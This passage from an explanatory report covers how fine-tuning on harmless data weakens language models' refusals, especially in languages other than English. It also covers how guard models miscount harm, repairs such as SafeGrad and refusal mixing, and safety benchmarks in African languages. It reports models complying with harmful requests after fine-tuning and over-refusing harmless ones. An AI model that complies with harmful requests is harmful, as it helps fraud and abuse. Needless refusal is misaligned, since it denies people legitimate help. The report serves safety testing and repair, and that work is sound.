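The two papers partly disagree about where the change happens. Guo and colleagues locate it mainly in the final layers, while Cao and colleagues could already see it halfway through the network in five of their eight models. The probe was less accurate on requests from other collections, even before fine-tuning. On those requests, in the runs that weakened refusal, it kept 84% of its separation at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the template, a smaller contrast than on the original requests.

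Nobody has shown conclusively why harmless examples have this effect. A plausible explanation is that every example in Alpaca or Dolly shows someone asking for something and the assistant immediately providing it. This training makes the model more likely to begin its responses helpfully in general, and no example teaches it to refuse. A maths dataset teaches a narrower habit, which may carry over less to a question about robbing banks.

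In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets but replaced the answers with ones the model itself had written. Fine-tuning on this data did far less damage to safety than fine-tuning on the original answers. The damage therefore seems to come much more from learning to answer in a new way than from fine-tuning itself.

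### Conflicting results on maths and medical data

Local firms have reason to worry about refusals even when they fine-tune only on task data. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) is mainly about a method for protecting refusals, but it also includes a comparison in which Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA. Depending on the benchmark, 34% to 39% of harmful requests succeeded after training on GSM8K, and 33% to 38% after MedQA. Cao and colleagues also used LoRA with the same model and datasets, but found harmful compliance of 0.3% after GSM8K and at most 1.4% after MedQA.

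Random seeds are unlikely to explain such a large gap, because all three of Cao and colleagues' GSM8K runs on this model ended at 0.3%. The test requests can't account for much of it either, because both teams used AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found a success rate of 36% on it.

Differences in training settings are a more plausible explanation. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri don't state the learning rate or the number of steps for their LoRA runs. A higher learning rate could explain the greater damage, given Qi and colleagues' findings, and so could longer training. Guo and colleagues also found that LoRA protects refusals in short runs but less so as the amount of data grows. However, the runs in which Cao and colleagues saw no weakening showed no trend towards it over their 200 steps, so any damage from longer training would have to start later.

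The prompt template may also affect how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that training Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K made it less safe under every template tried, but chat-format templates were generally safer than plain text. Cao and colleagues used each model's own chat template, while Asif and Mohammadi Amiri don't specify which template they used.

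The teams may also have counted harmful answers differently. In Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's results, the rates of successful attacks and refusals always add up to 100%, so a lecture or a garbled reply may have counted as a success. Cao and colleagues would have counted neither as harmful compliance. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because the judge also gave 42% of the AdvBench answers the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. Oddly, that is more than the share counted as successful attacks, and the mismatch is wider for the protected model, where 24% of answers received those ratings but only 3.5% counted as successful.

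Cao and colleagues repeated their runs, used two judges and published the result for every model, so their figures deserve more weight. But maths problems can still weaken refusals, as they did in the team's own runs on OLMo and in the earlier runs on Llama 2. A firm whose data looks like GSM8K or MedQA is more likely to keep its model's refusals than one whose data looks like Alpaca, but it should still run the test.

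Even in careful tests, a fine-tuned model's safety score can vary from run to run. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models five times each on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then measured what share of 440 unsafe instructions the models carried out. After four passes through Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B scored between 73% and 82%, depending on the random seed. Scores also changed when the same model was retested, because the choice of each word involved some randomness, as it usually does in chat services. When asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one model replied with a reprimand the first time and wrote the abuse the second time.

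The high scores in that experiment call for some caution because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained versions, which would have had few refusals to lose. The point about instability doesn't depend on which versions were tested. Measurement noise could explain a difference of a few points between two test results, but not a rise from 1% to 40%.

### What a firm would see

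Suppose the clinic company in Nairobi builds its assistant on Llama-3.1-8B and receives 100,000 messages a month, of which 100 ask for something harmful. Before fine-tuning, the model would answer about one of those 100. After any of the nine LoRA runs that weakened its refusals, it would answer between 34 and 59. After full fine-tuning on the same kinds of data, it would answer between 54 and 84. After the runs on maths or medical exams, it would still answer about one.

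These figures only illustrate the scale, and the true number could be well above or below the range. The number of harmful messages is made up, and benchmark requests differ from real ones. They are in English and tend to state their bad purpose openly, as the one about the bank does. The clinic's users would write in Swahili, in which refusals may weaken by a different amount, and most of the dangerous questions would come from people who mean no harm. Someone who did mean harm could rephrase a refused request until it worked.

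In this example, the clinic might not notice the problem, because even 59 harmful answers are only 0.06% of the month's replies. A nurse who read 1,000 replies chosen at random would have a 55% to 71% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

Trying a few shocking requests before launch may not reveal that a model's refusals have weakened, because a weakened model still refuses some of them. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B listed tools for collecting email addresses from websites, which is useful to spammers, but still refused to explain how to steal personal information for fraud. If a model answers 34% of harmful requests and the founder tries three at random, there is a 29% chance that it refuses all three.

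An assistant that had lost its refusals would still seem to work in other ways. Qi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models remained capable at ordinary tasks and improved slightly on some. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy on science questions fell by about 10% under the same kind of training that made refusals collapse. A firm that tests only whether its assistant has become better at Swahili or at booking appointments could see steady progress without noticing that the refusals are disappearing.

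### Fault without bad data

In many industries, a company that causes harm has used bad materials or cut a corner, but the clinic might have done neither. Its training data could be accurate, lawful and polite, with nothing for a harmful-content filter to remove. The clinic would still have caused the change, in the sense that the model refused before the clinic trained it and complied afterwards.

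Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that if a model maker builds in safeguards and a customer accidentally removes them by fine-tuning, this may break the causal link between the maker and the harm. They doubted that existing law clearly made anyone liable. In the clinic's case, a court would see that the model had refused over 99% of harmful requests before a firm changed it. That makes the firm look like the cause, even though the refusals were fragile because of how the maker had trained them.

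Research showing that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals has been public since October 2023, but a small developer could easily have missed it. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers probably don't know that fine-tuning has made their model less safe. They offer no survey to support this, but it is plausible for a company with four employees. A model maker with its own safety researchers has a much weaker excuse for not knowing.

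Qi and colleagues wrote that a company fine-tuning a model for a school app must invest as much in safety as the model's original developer, which is unrealistic for a small firm. A few months later, the same seven researchers made a more practical recommendation in a policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). They argued that model companies should tell customers that guardrails may not survive fine-tuning, and that customers should get the tools to restore them.

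The computing for a basic check is cheap. Cao and colleagues needed about half an hour on one H200 chip to fine-tune their 30-billion-weight model, record its hidden states and generate its answers to the test. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed for Sunflower, that is about $2, not counting the cost of judging the answers. It is harder for the clinic to know that it needs the check and to find suitable test requests in Swahili.

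Companies that fine-tune models on their own servers can run the safety check for their customers. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's online service, again on Alpaca and Dolly, and the model became slightly safer. The service's log recorded a safety evaluation. In 2023, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the same kind of data through OpenAI's service had made it less safe, so the company appears to have added protection since. The maker of an open-weight model cannot add such a check when the clinic fine-tunes the model on its own machine.

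The maker can still warn the clinic. A clear warning would fulfill part of the maker's responsibility to the people downstream. A firm that read the warning and launched without testing would bear more responsibility, because it could no longer say it didn't know about the risk.

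## Checking and repairing a fine-tuned assistant that serves several languages

A firm that decides to test its assistant after reading such a warning still has to choose which languages to test. A service in Uganda or Malaysia may handle several at once, and researchers have only recently measured how much an English test misses.

### What an English test misses

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 1,000 harmless instructions and answers. They trained each copy on the data in one of nine languages: English, Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish or Tagalog. They used three random seeds and two training lengths, and added some runs at gentler settings. Including the six originals, they had 357 models to compare.

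The test used 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark. Native speakers checked every translated request and rewrote those whose meaning had changed. Each fine-tuned model answered in English and in the language of its training data. Software then translated the non-English answers into English, and another model judged whether each answer complied with the request.

After fine-tuning on Portuguese data, Gemma-3-4B answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as it had before. Copies of the model fine-tuned on other languages generally answered fewer harmful requests in English, so someone testing only in English would probably have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

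Training Gemma-3-1B on Portuguese data at the gentler settings raised its harmful compliance from 30.2% to 36.8% in English and from 17.7% to 42.5% in Portuguese. A firm that tested only in English would have seen the 7-point rise and missed the 25-point rise in Portuguese. An English-only test can also show a rise when harmful compliance in the other language has fallen. Training Llama-3.2-1B on Hindi data at the stronger settings raised its harmful compliance from 34.5% to 50.5% in English but lowered it from 23.0% to 13.7% in Hindi.

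A model may comply with fewer harmful requests after training without having become safer. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, complied with 42.3% of the harmful requests in Hindi before training and 4.8% afterwards, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, which suggests that the training had simply damaged it. A firm also could not judge a model's safety by its usefulness, because as harmful compliance rose, scores on a short knowledge test rose in some models and fell in others.

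Hawkins and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights, in English and Hindi, and the models then complied with harmful requests less often. Cao and colleagues found the opposite in every run of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on general instructions or code. The benchmarks may explain part of the difference, because the Qwen models already complied with many SORRY-Bench requests before fine-tuning, which left more room for a fall. The training answers also came from a different source, Google's Gemini, and the style of the answers affects how much damage fine-tuning does. Whatever the explanation, a firm can't determine the risk from the model's name alone.

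The study included no African language. The back-translation was also less reliable for languages with less data. Reviewers judged over 90% of the translated answers accurate in six languages, but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog. These translation errors matter less for the large changes than for the small ones, because a compliant answer is usually recognisable even in a clumsy translation.

### A support assistant in English, Korean and Chinese

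In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) imitated a business that wants one support assistant for customers in three languages. They started from Tiny Aya Global, an open-weight model from the Canadian company Cohere. With 3.35 billion weights, it is small enough to fine-tune on a laptop. They trained it with LoRA on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese (1,800 rows in total). They did this three times with different seeds, and registered their main predictions after seeing the result of one run but before testing the other two.

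The test used 291 plainly harmful requests from the MultiJail benchmark, in the three training languages and in Swahili. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, labelled every answer as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the team counted controversial and unsafe answers as flagged.

The share of flagged answers rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean and from 8.6% to about 13% in Chinese. In English it went from 6.9% to 7.8%, which the team could not distinguish from no change, though a rise of almost 4 points would also fit the data. A business that ran this test only in English would have concluded that its training had done no harm.

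The flagged share in Korean still rose to about 18% after the team removed all the Korean training data and trained on English and Chinese alone. They had suspected that the Korean data was the cause, because 7 of the 30 Korean rows they spot-checked were faulty. Training on only 600 rows of English also raised the share by 8 points. A firm therefore has to test every language its assistant will serve, including those that were not in the training data.

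The same models answered in six other languages. Flagged answers rose by 12 points in Thai, 9 in Javanese and 8 in Vietnamese, but nobody has checked how accurately the guard classifies answers in those languages.

One reason for doubt is that this fine-tuning was not very good. It lowered the model's general helpfulness score from 6.32 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and a business might reject such a model before any safety test. The team therefore also trained Tiny Aya to summarise news articles. The model became clearly better at summarising, but flagged Korean answers still rose by 4.5 points. General damage therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although the helpfulness score fell here too and the rise in flagged answers was only about a third as large as in the first experiment.

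### Testing the guard against native readers

All these figures depend on the guard's labels. If fine-tuning changes a model's style, for example by making its answers shorter, a guard might flag more answers even though they are no more harmful. Small firms are likely to rely on guards because paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive, so it matters how accurate a guard's counts are.

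Nikkumbh and colleagues first labelled 120 answers themselves, 30 in each language, without seeing the guard's verdicts. They wanted the verdicts to match at least 80% of their labels. In Korean, the guard's verdicts matched 24 of the 30 labels, just meeting the target, while those of three other automatic judges matched only 18, 20 and 22.

The team then gave four readers Korean answers from the original model and from one fine-tuned copy, without showing which model wrote each answer. One reader was an author, and the other three (A, B and C in the table) were native Korean speakers from outside the team. The table shows how many answers each reader marked unsafe and how many the guard flagged on the same requests. It also includes results for IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, on which the team repeated the experiment.

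| Model | Reader | Requests | Reader: before → after fine-tuning | Guard: before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | Author | 145 | 5 → 11 | 6 → 18 |
| Tiny Aya | A | 225 | 11 → 28 | 13 → 54 |
| Tiny Aya | B | 150 | 26 → 52 | 12 → 53 |
| Tiny Aya | C | 150 | 12 → 39 | 12 → 53 |
| Granite | Author | 150 | 83 → 84 | 31 → 66 |
| Granite | A | 75 | 9 → 14 | 12 → 30 |
| Granite | B | 50 | 9 → 20 | 9 → 23 |
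| Granite | C | 49 | 7 → 15 | 8 → 22 |

The raw counts for Tiny Aya exaggerate the rise in harmful answers found by the outside readers, because their samples contained a large share of the requests on which the guard had changed its verdict. After correcting for this, the team estimated a rise of 6.0 points from reader A's marks, 10.4 from B's and 9.6 from C's, compared with 14.1 from the guard's verdicts on the same fine-tuned copy. All three outside readers therefore confirmed that the Korean answers had become more harmful, but the estimated rises were about 40% to 75% of the guard's.

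The author's marks on Tiny Aya differed in the same direction, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The author also knew what the team expected and could often guess from an answer's length which model had written it. Readers B and C marked 80 English answers as well and found no increase, which makes it less likely that they simply disliked the fine-tuned model's style.

Another check used harmless questions worded to look dangerous. The guard flagged 5.6% of the original model's Korean answers to them and 11.1% of the fine-tuned model's. If a change in style alone caused this increase, and inflated the main result by the same amount, the Korean rise of 12.7 points would shrink to 7.2, close to the lower end of what the readers found. But nobody read the answers in this check, and some may have been harmful.

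The guard model's count of harmful answers is good evidence that something has changed, but it does not reliably show how much. A firm should not report "18% harmful answers" to a regulator or a customer based on a guard model alone.

### Swahili, and the weaker evidence from Granite

In Swahili, the share of flagged answers barely changed, from 6.2% to 6.5%. This should not reassure the clinic in Nairobi, because the guard missed the 80% target in Swahili. Even that comparison was unreliable, because nobody on the team reads Swahili and they labelled English translations. Other measurements suggest that the model became less safe. It refused about half of the harmful Swahili requests before fine-tuning and about 42% afterwards, although the training data contained no Swahili.

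The team also translated the Swahili answers that the guard had passed into English and ran the guard again. The flagged share was now 18% for the original model and 25% to 29% for the fine-tuned ones. These percentages mean little, because rechecking only the passed answers can only add flags and nobody checked the translations. Still, the guard may have missed harmful Swahili answers that a guard built for African languages might catch.

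The Granite results are less certain for a different reason. The guard and all the outside readers agree only on Tiny Aya. On Granite, the guard flagged 40.3% of Korean answers after fine-tuning, up from 19.2%, again with no detected change in English. But the author found no difference, and reader A's 9 against 14 could be chance. Readers B and C did detect a rise, on a smaller set of requests that the team chose after seeing the earlier results. The guard also flagged more Korean answers to harmless questions after fine-tuning, 17.1% instead of 4.0%. Nikkumbh and colleagues call the Granite rise likely but not established, which seems right.

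### Repairs during training

A firm that finds such a rise can try to repair the model. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library of repair methods and argues that the developer who fine-tuned the model is usually best placed to use them, since the damage exists only in that developer's copy. This argument concerns access to the model and doesn't address whether the developer has the money or skill to repair it.

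Their own example resembles the clinic's case. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions held steady. So fine-tuning on medical conversations can weaken refusals badly, even though fine-tuning on exam questions did little damage in Cao and colleagues' runs.

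The simplest repair is to add refusals to the training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues prompted the original Tiny Aya with harmful requests kept out of the test, and collected 47 of its refusals: 18 in English, 13 in Korean and 16 in Chinese. They mixed these into the 1,800 harmless rows, using either one or five copies of each.

The alternative was SafeGrad, a method from Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. At each training step, a program computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust every weight. SafeGrad computes one gradient, *g*, from the firm's data and another, *s*, from a set of refusals. The safety gradient *s* keeps the model's word probabilities on harmful requests close to those of the original model. If the two gradients conflict, meaning that *g* · *s* is negative, SafeGrad removes the part of *g* that points against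 *s*:

*g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *s* / ‖*s*‖²) *s*

It then adds *s* to the result and updates the weights. The model still learns the firm's task, except where a step would directly undo the refusals.

The table gives Tiny Aya's results in percent. The four fine-tuned rows are averages of two runs. Over-refusal is the share of harmless questions worded to look dangerous that the model declined.

| Training | Flagged Korean answers | Over-refusal in English | Over-refusal in Korean |
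|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.2 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| SafeGrad | 8.9 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 47 refusals, one copy | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.4 |
| 47 refusals, five copies | 6.2 | 15.0 | 10.6 |

Using five copies of the refusals brought the flagged share almost back to its original level. SafeGrad reversed about two-thirds of the rise but kept over-refusal near its level before fine-tuning. Helpfulness scores did not measurably differ between the two repairs.

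The better choice depends on the service. A patient who asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous may be worried about a child who has swallowed some, and a refusal could do harm. A clinic might therefore accept SafeGrad's weaker protection, while the operator of a general chatbot for teenagers might prefer the extra refusals. Real users ask far fewer alarming-sounding questions than this test contains, so over-refusal rates in service would be lower than in the table.

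There are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. The 47 refusals came from the same benchmark as the test, which may make both repairs look better than they are. On another set of harmful requests, though, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of flagged Korean answers by 10.5 points, and mixing in five copies of the refusals removed 8.5 of those points, against 7.2 for SafeGrad. No person has read the repaired models' answers, and the guard may be passing answers because they contain explicit refusal phrases, which mixing teaches. The team tried each method in only one configuration. They also received mentorship and computing credits from Lexsi Labs, the company behind SafeTune, but their results favoured the plain method over the one they ran through the company's library.

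It is a little surprising that SafeGrad helped Tiny Aya, because Yi and colleagues designed it for a different situation, in which a company fine-tunes models for customers and some of them slip harmful examples into their data. On purely harmless data, they found almost no conflict between the two gradients (an average cosine similarity of 0.02, where negative values mean conflict). Individual steps can still conflict when the average is near zero, but much of SafeGrad's benefit for Tiny Aya may have come from the added refusal gradient, which has much the same effect as mixing refusals into the data.

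Their own comparison fits this reading. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, mixing in safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad, with about 3% of answers unsafe under each method. When 25% were harmful, 37.5% of answers were unsafe with mixing and 4.2% with SafeGrad. A firm that trusts its data can probably use mixing, the simpler method, but one that trains on unfiltered chat logs has more reason to try SafeGrad.

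Both methods need a model that already refuses in the right language. Nikkumbh and colleagues could collect only 7 usable Korean refusals from Granite. A firm working in Lugbara might get none, and would then have to write its own or translate them from English.

### Patches after training

A firm can also patch a finished model's weights without retraining it. Seth and colleagues took the difference in weights between the original model and a safety-trained copy, and added it to a Llama model tuned on legal text. This took seconds and raised the model's refusal rate from 51.9% to 72.8%, though retraining it with SafeGrad reached 93.6%. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) strengthens the direction in a model's hidden states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This raised the average safety score of eight Llama-3.2-1B variants from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100,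 but made over-refusal noticeably worse in a group of larger Qwen models. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar patch that acts mainly on harmful requests. It cut the rate of harmful answers about finance from 71.8% to 7.0% in one Gemma model, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% in a Llama model.

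Patches suit a firm that downloaded somebody else's fine-tuned model and can't access its training data. But the evidence for them comes from English benchmarks, so a firm that serves Swahili speakers would also have to test the patched model in Swahili.

### Safety notes on model cards

Such a firm would first look at the model card to see whether anyone had tested the model. In January 2026, Han and Takahashi gathered 2,688 fine-tuned versions of four popular small models from Hugging Face and kept the 1,298 whose cards contained words connected with fine-tuning or safety. They then used a language model to answer four questions about each card.

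By its count, 1,067 of the cards stated the fine-tuning task and 1,060 named the method, but only 362 identified the training data and 147 mentioned safety. Those 147 are 11% of the cards reviewed and 5% of all the models gathered. Some cards that the keyword filter dropped may have discussed safety in other words, perhaps in other languages.

Fewer than 147 developers described a safeguard, because the question covered any safety-related intention. One card counted as a "yes" was for a Llama version whose developer had deliberately removed its refusals. A safety note also didn't predict how a model behaved. Among the models that Han and Takahashi tested themselves, one with a safety note on its card had been trained on a content-safety dataset, yet it scored 14 points lower on safety than the original Llama. Another, with no note, scored 6 points higher than the original.

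Nearly all developers leave safety notes out of their model cards, so Sunbird's cards for Sunflower, which warn about medical and legal use, are better than most. The clinic therefore cannot take a missing note as a sign that a developer is careless. It also cannot treat a safety note as a test result.

### What a small team would need

The clinic could repeat most of Nikkumbh and colleagues' check on its own assistant. It would have to test both the original model and the fine-tuned one to see what the training changed.

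The team would need a few hundred harmful requests in each language the assistant serves, and a similar number of harmless ones to measure over-refusal and the guard's false alarms. MultiJail is free to use and includes Swahili, Vietnamese, Javanese and Bengali. Hawkins and colleagues have released their checked translations of SORRY-Bench, which include Hindi and Tagalog. For Luganda or Acholi, the team would have to translate a set itself and ask a native speaker to check it. Even in MultiJail, a check of 20 requests found one Korean and one Chinese translation whose meaning differed from the original.

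Public test requests also miss harms specific to one service. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a lending assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, which a lender might accept. But on requests designed to draw out discrimination, 96% of its answers justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion, up from 67% before fine-tuning. Their best repair reduced this only to 83%. A clinic would likewise have to write its own test requests about doses, pregnancy and self-harm, preferably with a nurse.

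At least one native speaker, and preferably two, should read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Reader A took at most 72 to 101 minutes to mark 640 rows. A team can save time by giving readers all the requests on which the guard's verdict changed, but only a random sample of the rest, since nearly all the extra unsafe answers that reader A found were in the first group. The random sample should be much larger for a language in which the guard performs badly, such as Swahili. The readers should come from outside the project. They will see disturbing text, so they need a warning and the freedom to stop.

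The computing is cheap for a model of this size. Each ordinary fine-tuning run on the 1,800 rows took about 78 minutes on an Apple laptop, and SafeGrad added about 14% to that time. The cloud computers rented for the team's further experiments cost $39.60 at list price. One full round of test questions produced 473,000 tokens of answers, which takes about an hour at the speed the team measured on an A100 chip. Testing the model before and after fine-tuning would therefore take about two hours. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed for Sunflower, each check would cost roughly $10 to $15, including some added time for the guard. Checking a model the size of Sunflower 14B would probably cost several times as much.

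Skill is harder to find. Someone has to run the training and the guard, compare the two models' answers to each request, and notice when a tool malfunctions. Nikkumbh and colleagues reported 26 bugs and gaps in the software they used. One could make SafeGrad switch to ordinary fine-tuning without warning, so a firm might have shipped an unprotected model while believing it had been repaired. Lexsi Labs has since fixed that fault.

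AI coding assistants have made this work easier. They wrote most of the code and analysis for a team of three, who directed them and finished the whole project within November 2026. The team had academic training and a company's support, though, whereas the clinic's only engineer may also be running the booking system. Preparing the requests and scripts is mostly a one-time job for each language, but the clinic would have to pay its readers again after every retraining.

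## Safety tests in African and Indonesian languages

The clinic's team could take some of its test requests from existing research. Since mid-2025, several research groups have assembled harmful requests in African and Indonesian languages and had native speakers check them. Their results show that a common way of scoring such tests can make a bad model look safe.

### Ten African languages in AfriGuard

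*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. It sorts harm into ten categories, drawing on an English benchmark, OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies, and African writing on AI policy.

For each language, they used xAI's Grok 3 model to invent about 500 situations set in countries where people speak it. Grok then wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each situation. In one Swahili example, fraudsters in Goma, in eastern Congo, pose as the UN refugee agency. A harmless request asks how to register a charity there, and a harmful one asks for a phishing email that solicits donations. This pairing shows whether a guard model reacts to the subject of a request instead of its intent. They reserved half of the roughly 2,000 requests per language for testing.

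Google's translation service translated everything into the African languages. Three native speakers per language then checked the translations, rated how realistic the situations were, and labelled each request safe or unsafe. They found about 99% or more of the situations plausible in every language except Wolof, where the figure was 85%.

The native speakers could reject unrealistic situations, but they could not add ones that Grok had not generated. The harmful requests also tend not to sound like those of a real criminal. For example, the one about Goma asks for "donor list building tips", which few real fraudsters would type. All three annotators agreed on the safe or unsafe label for 98.8% of requests, but the team had asked them to review their labels where agreement was low, so independent readers would probably agree less often.

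### Results for guards, general models and Sunflower

Azime and colleagues report most results as F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy. Precision, *P*, is the share of the requests a model flags as unsafe that really are unsafe. Recall, *R*, is the share of the unsafe requests that it flags. The F1 score is

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a guard is given 100 unsafe and 100 safe requests, and flags 60 of the unsafe ones and 20 of the safe ones. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 score is 67%. The team also calculated F1 for the "safe" label and averaged the two scores, weighted by the number of requests in each group. On this weighted score, a guard that labels requests at random gets about 50%, and one that labels every request safe gets 33%.

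Nearly half of the guard models that Azime and colleagues tested scored 53.1% or less in the African languages, little better than chance. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while the other guards more often flagged harmless ones. A firm working in Twi or Oromo may therefore have a guard that can hardly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which is a worse problem than the exaggerated counts in Korean.

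General-purpose models did better. The commercial ones mostly scored well, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in African languages than in English. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a version of Qwen trained further on African languages, was the best open-weight model, averaging 90.6%. A firm might therefore be better off screening its users' messages with such a model than with a well-known guard.

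The team also tested a 27-billion-weight version of Sunflower on the harder task of sorting requests into the ten categories. It scored 55% in African languages and 58% in English, roughly level with the best commercial models. Random guessing would score about 10%. Every model did badly on two categories, systemic risks and "ethical and moral risk", which covers manipulation that may be legal. Those categories overlap with others, so some errors may reflect unclear definitions.

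Sunflower's score shows that it can sort harmful requests by type, but not that it refuses them. Sunflower is not among the ten models whose answers the team compared, and the test languages include Swahili but not Luganda, Acholi or Lugbara.

### Models that look safe because they cannot write the language

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave 500 harmful requests in Hausa to Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba chat model, and used Google's Gemini to judge the answers. The reported refusal rate was 100%, but Gemini rated 96.2% of the answers as low in quality, and the examples printed in the paper are not refusals. Asked how to steal candles from an American shop, the model gave a garbled description of the shop. It answered mostly in Chinese when asked a harmless question about a millet dish.

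The perfect score resulted from Gemini's instructions, which allowed only two labels, safe and unsafe. A garbled answer counted as safe because it would not help a thief. A firm could therefore score well on such a test by deploying a model that cannot communicate with its customers.

Azime and colleagues used almost the opposite rule. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave no safety credit to answers that were harmless only because they were incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language. They call such answers "incidental non-assistance". The table shows some of their scores, out of 100, for how well models handled safe and unsafe requests and how well they wrote.

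| Model | Safety: African languages | Safety: English | Writing: African languages | Writing: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

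Much of the shortfall in Llama's score of 32.2 comes from bad writing, which this rule counts against safety, so the score does not mean that Llama helped with two-thirds of the harmful requests.

A model's safety score can depend more on the scoring rule than on the model. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 20, helps with 20 and writes nonsense in reply to 60. It would be 80% safe under the Hausa study's rule, which counts nonsense as safe, but 20% safe under AfriGuard's, which does not.

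*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding a third label, "deflected", for answers that neither refuse nor help. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to the benchmark's requests in seven African languages about as often as in English (38.1% against 39.9%). Its refusals fell from 56.3% in English to 17.8% in the African languages, and deflections made up the difference. Newer models understand more of the requests, which helps only if they also refuse them. GPT-5.2 still refused 83.1% of the African-language requests, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 32.6% of them, up from 13.9% in English.

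### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Automatic judges also make more mistakes in languages with little data, as Akinode and colleagues found when they compared theirs with human readers. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave six models 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language, rather than an automatic judge, scored a sample of about 120 answers per model in each language. The table gives percentages in the order English / Yoruba / Pidgin.

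| Model | Refused | Answered harmfully | Understood the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 0 / 8 | 34 / 11 / 46 | 82 / 8 / 50 |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 60 / 25 / 48 | 68 / 28 / 52 |

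Three models that refused some English requests refused none in Yoruba, although Aya 101 had refused few in English. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers a third as often in Yoruba as in English because it rarely understood the question and sometimes just repeated it. GPT-4o Mini understood most of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful answers more than twice as often as in English.

The results for Qwen3-32B should worry a local firm most, because Sunbird almost certainly adapted that model to make Sunflower 32B. In Yoruba, the model gave very few harmful answers, but it was also nearly useless because it understood so little. In Pidgin, which it mostly understood, it answered 28% of the requests harmfully, twice its rate in English. Teaching Qwen to speak Yoruba would remove the incomprehension that kept harmful answers down, and ordinary language training doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful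 requests. The study didn't train a model to test whether harmful answers would increase, and Pidgin is an imperfect stand-in for Yoruba because it is so close to English.

GPT-4o Mini was scored as understanding only half of the English requests, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of them, so the annotators may have marked its short refusals as showing no understanding, though they evidently didn't do this with Gemini. Small differences in comprehension scores between models therefore mean little, but a fall from 99% to 8% is too large for such marking to explain. The study also tested older models with single messages, and it included no harmless requests, so it could not measure over-refusal.

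### Recognising harm without refusing

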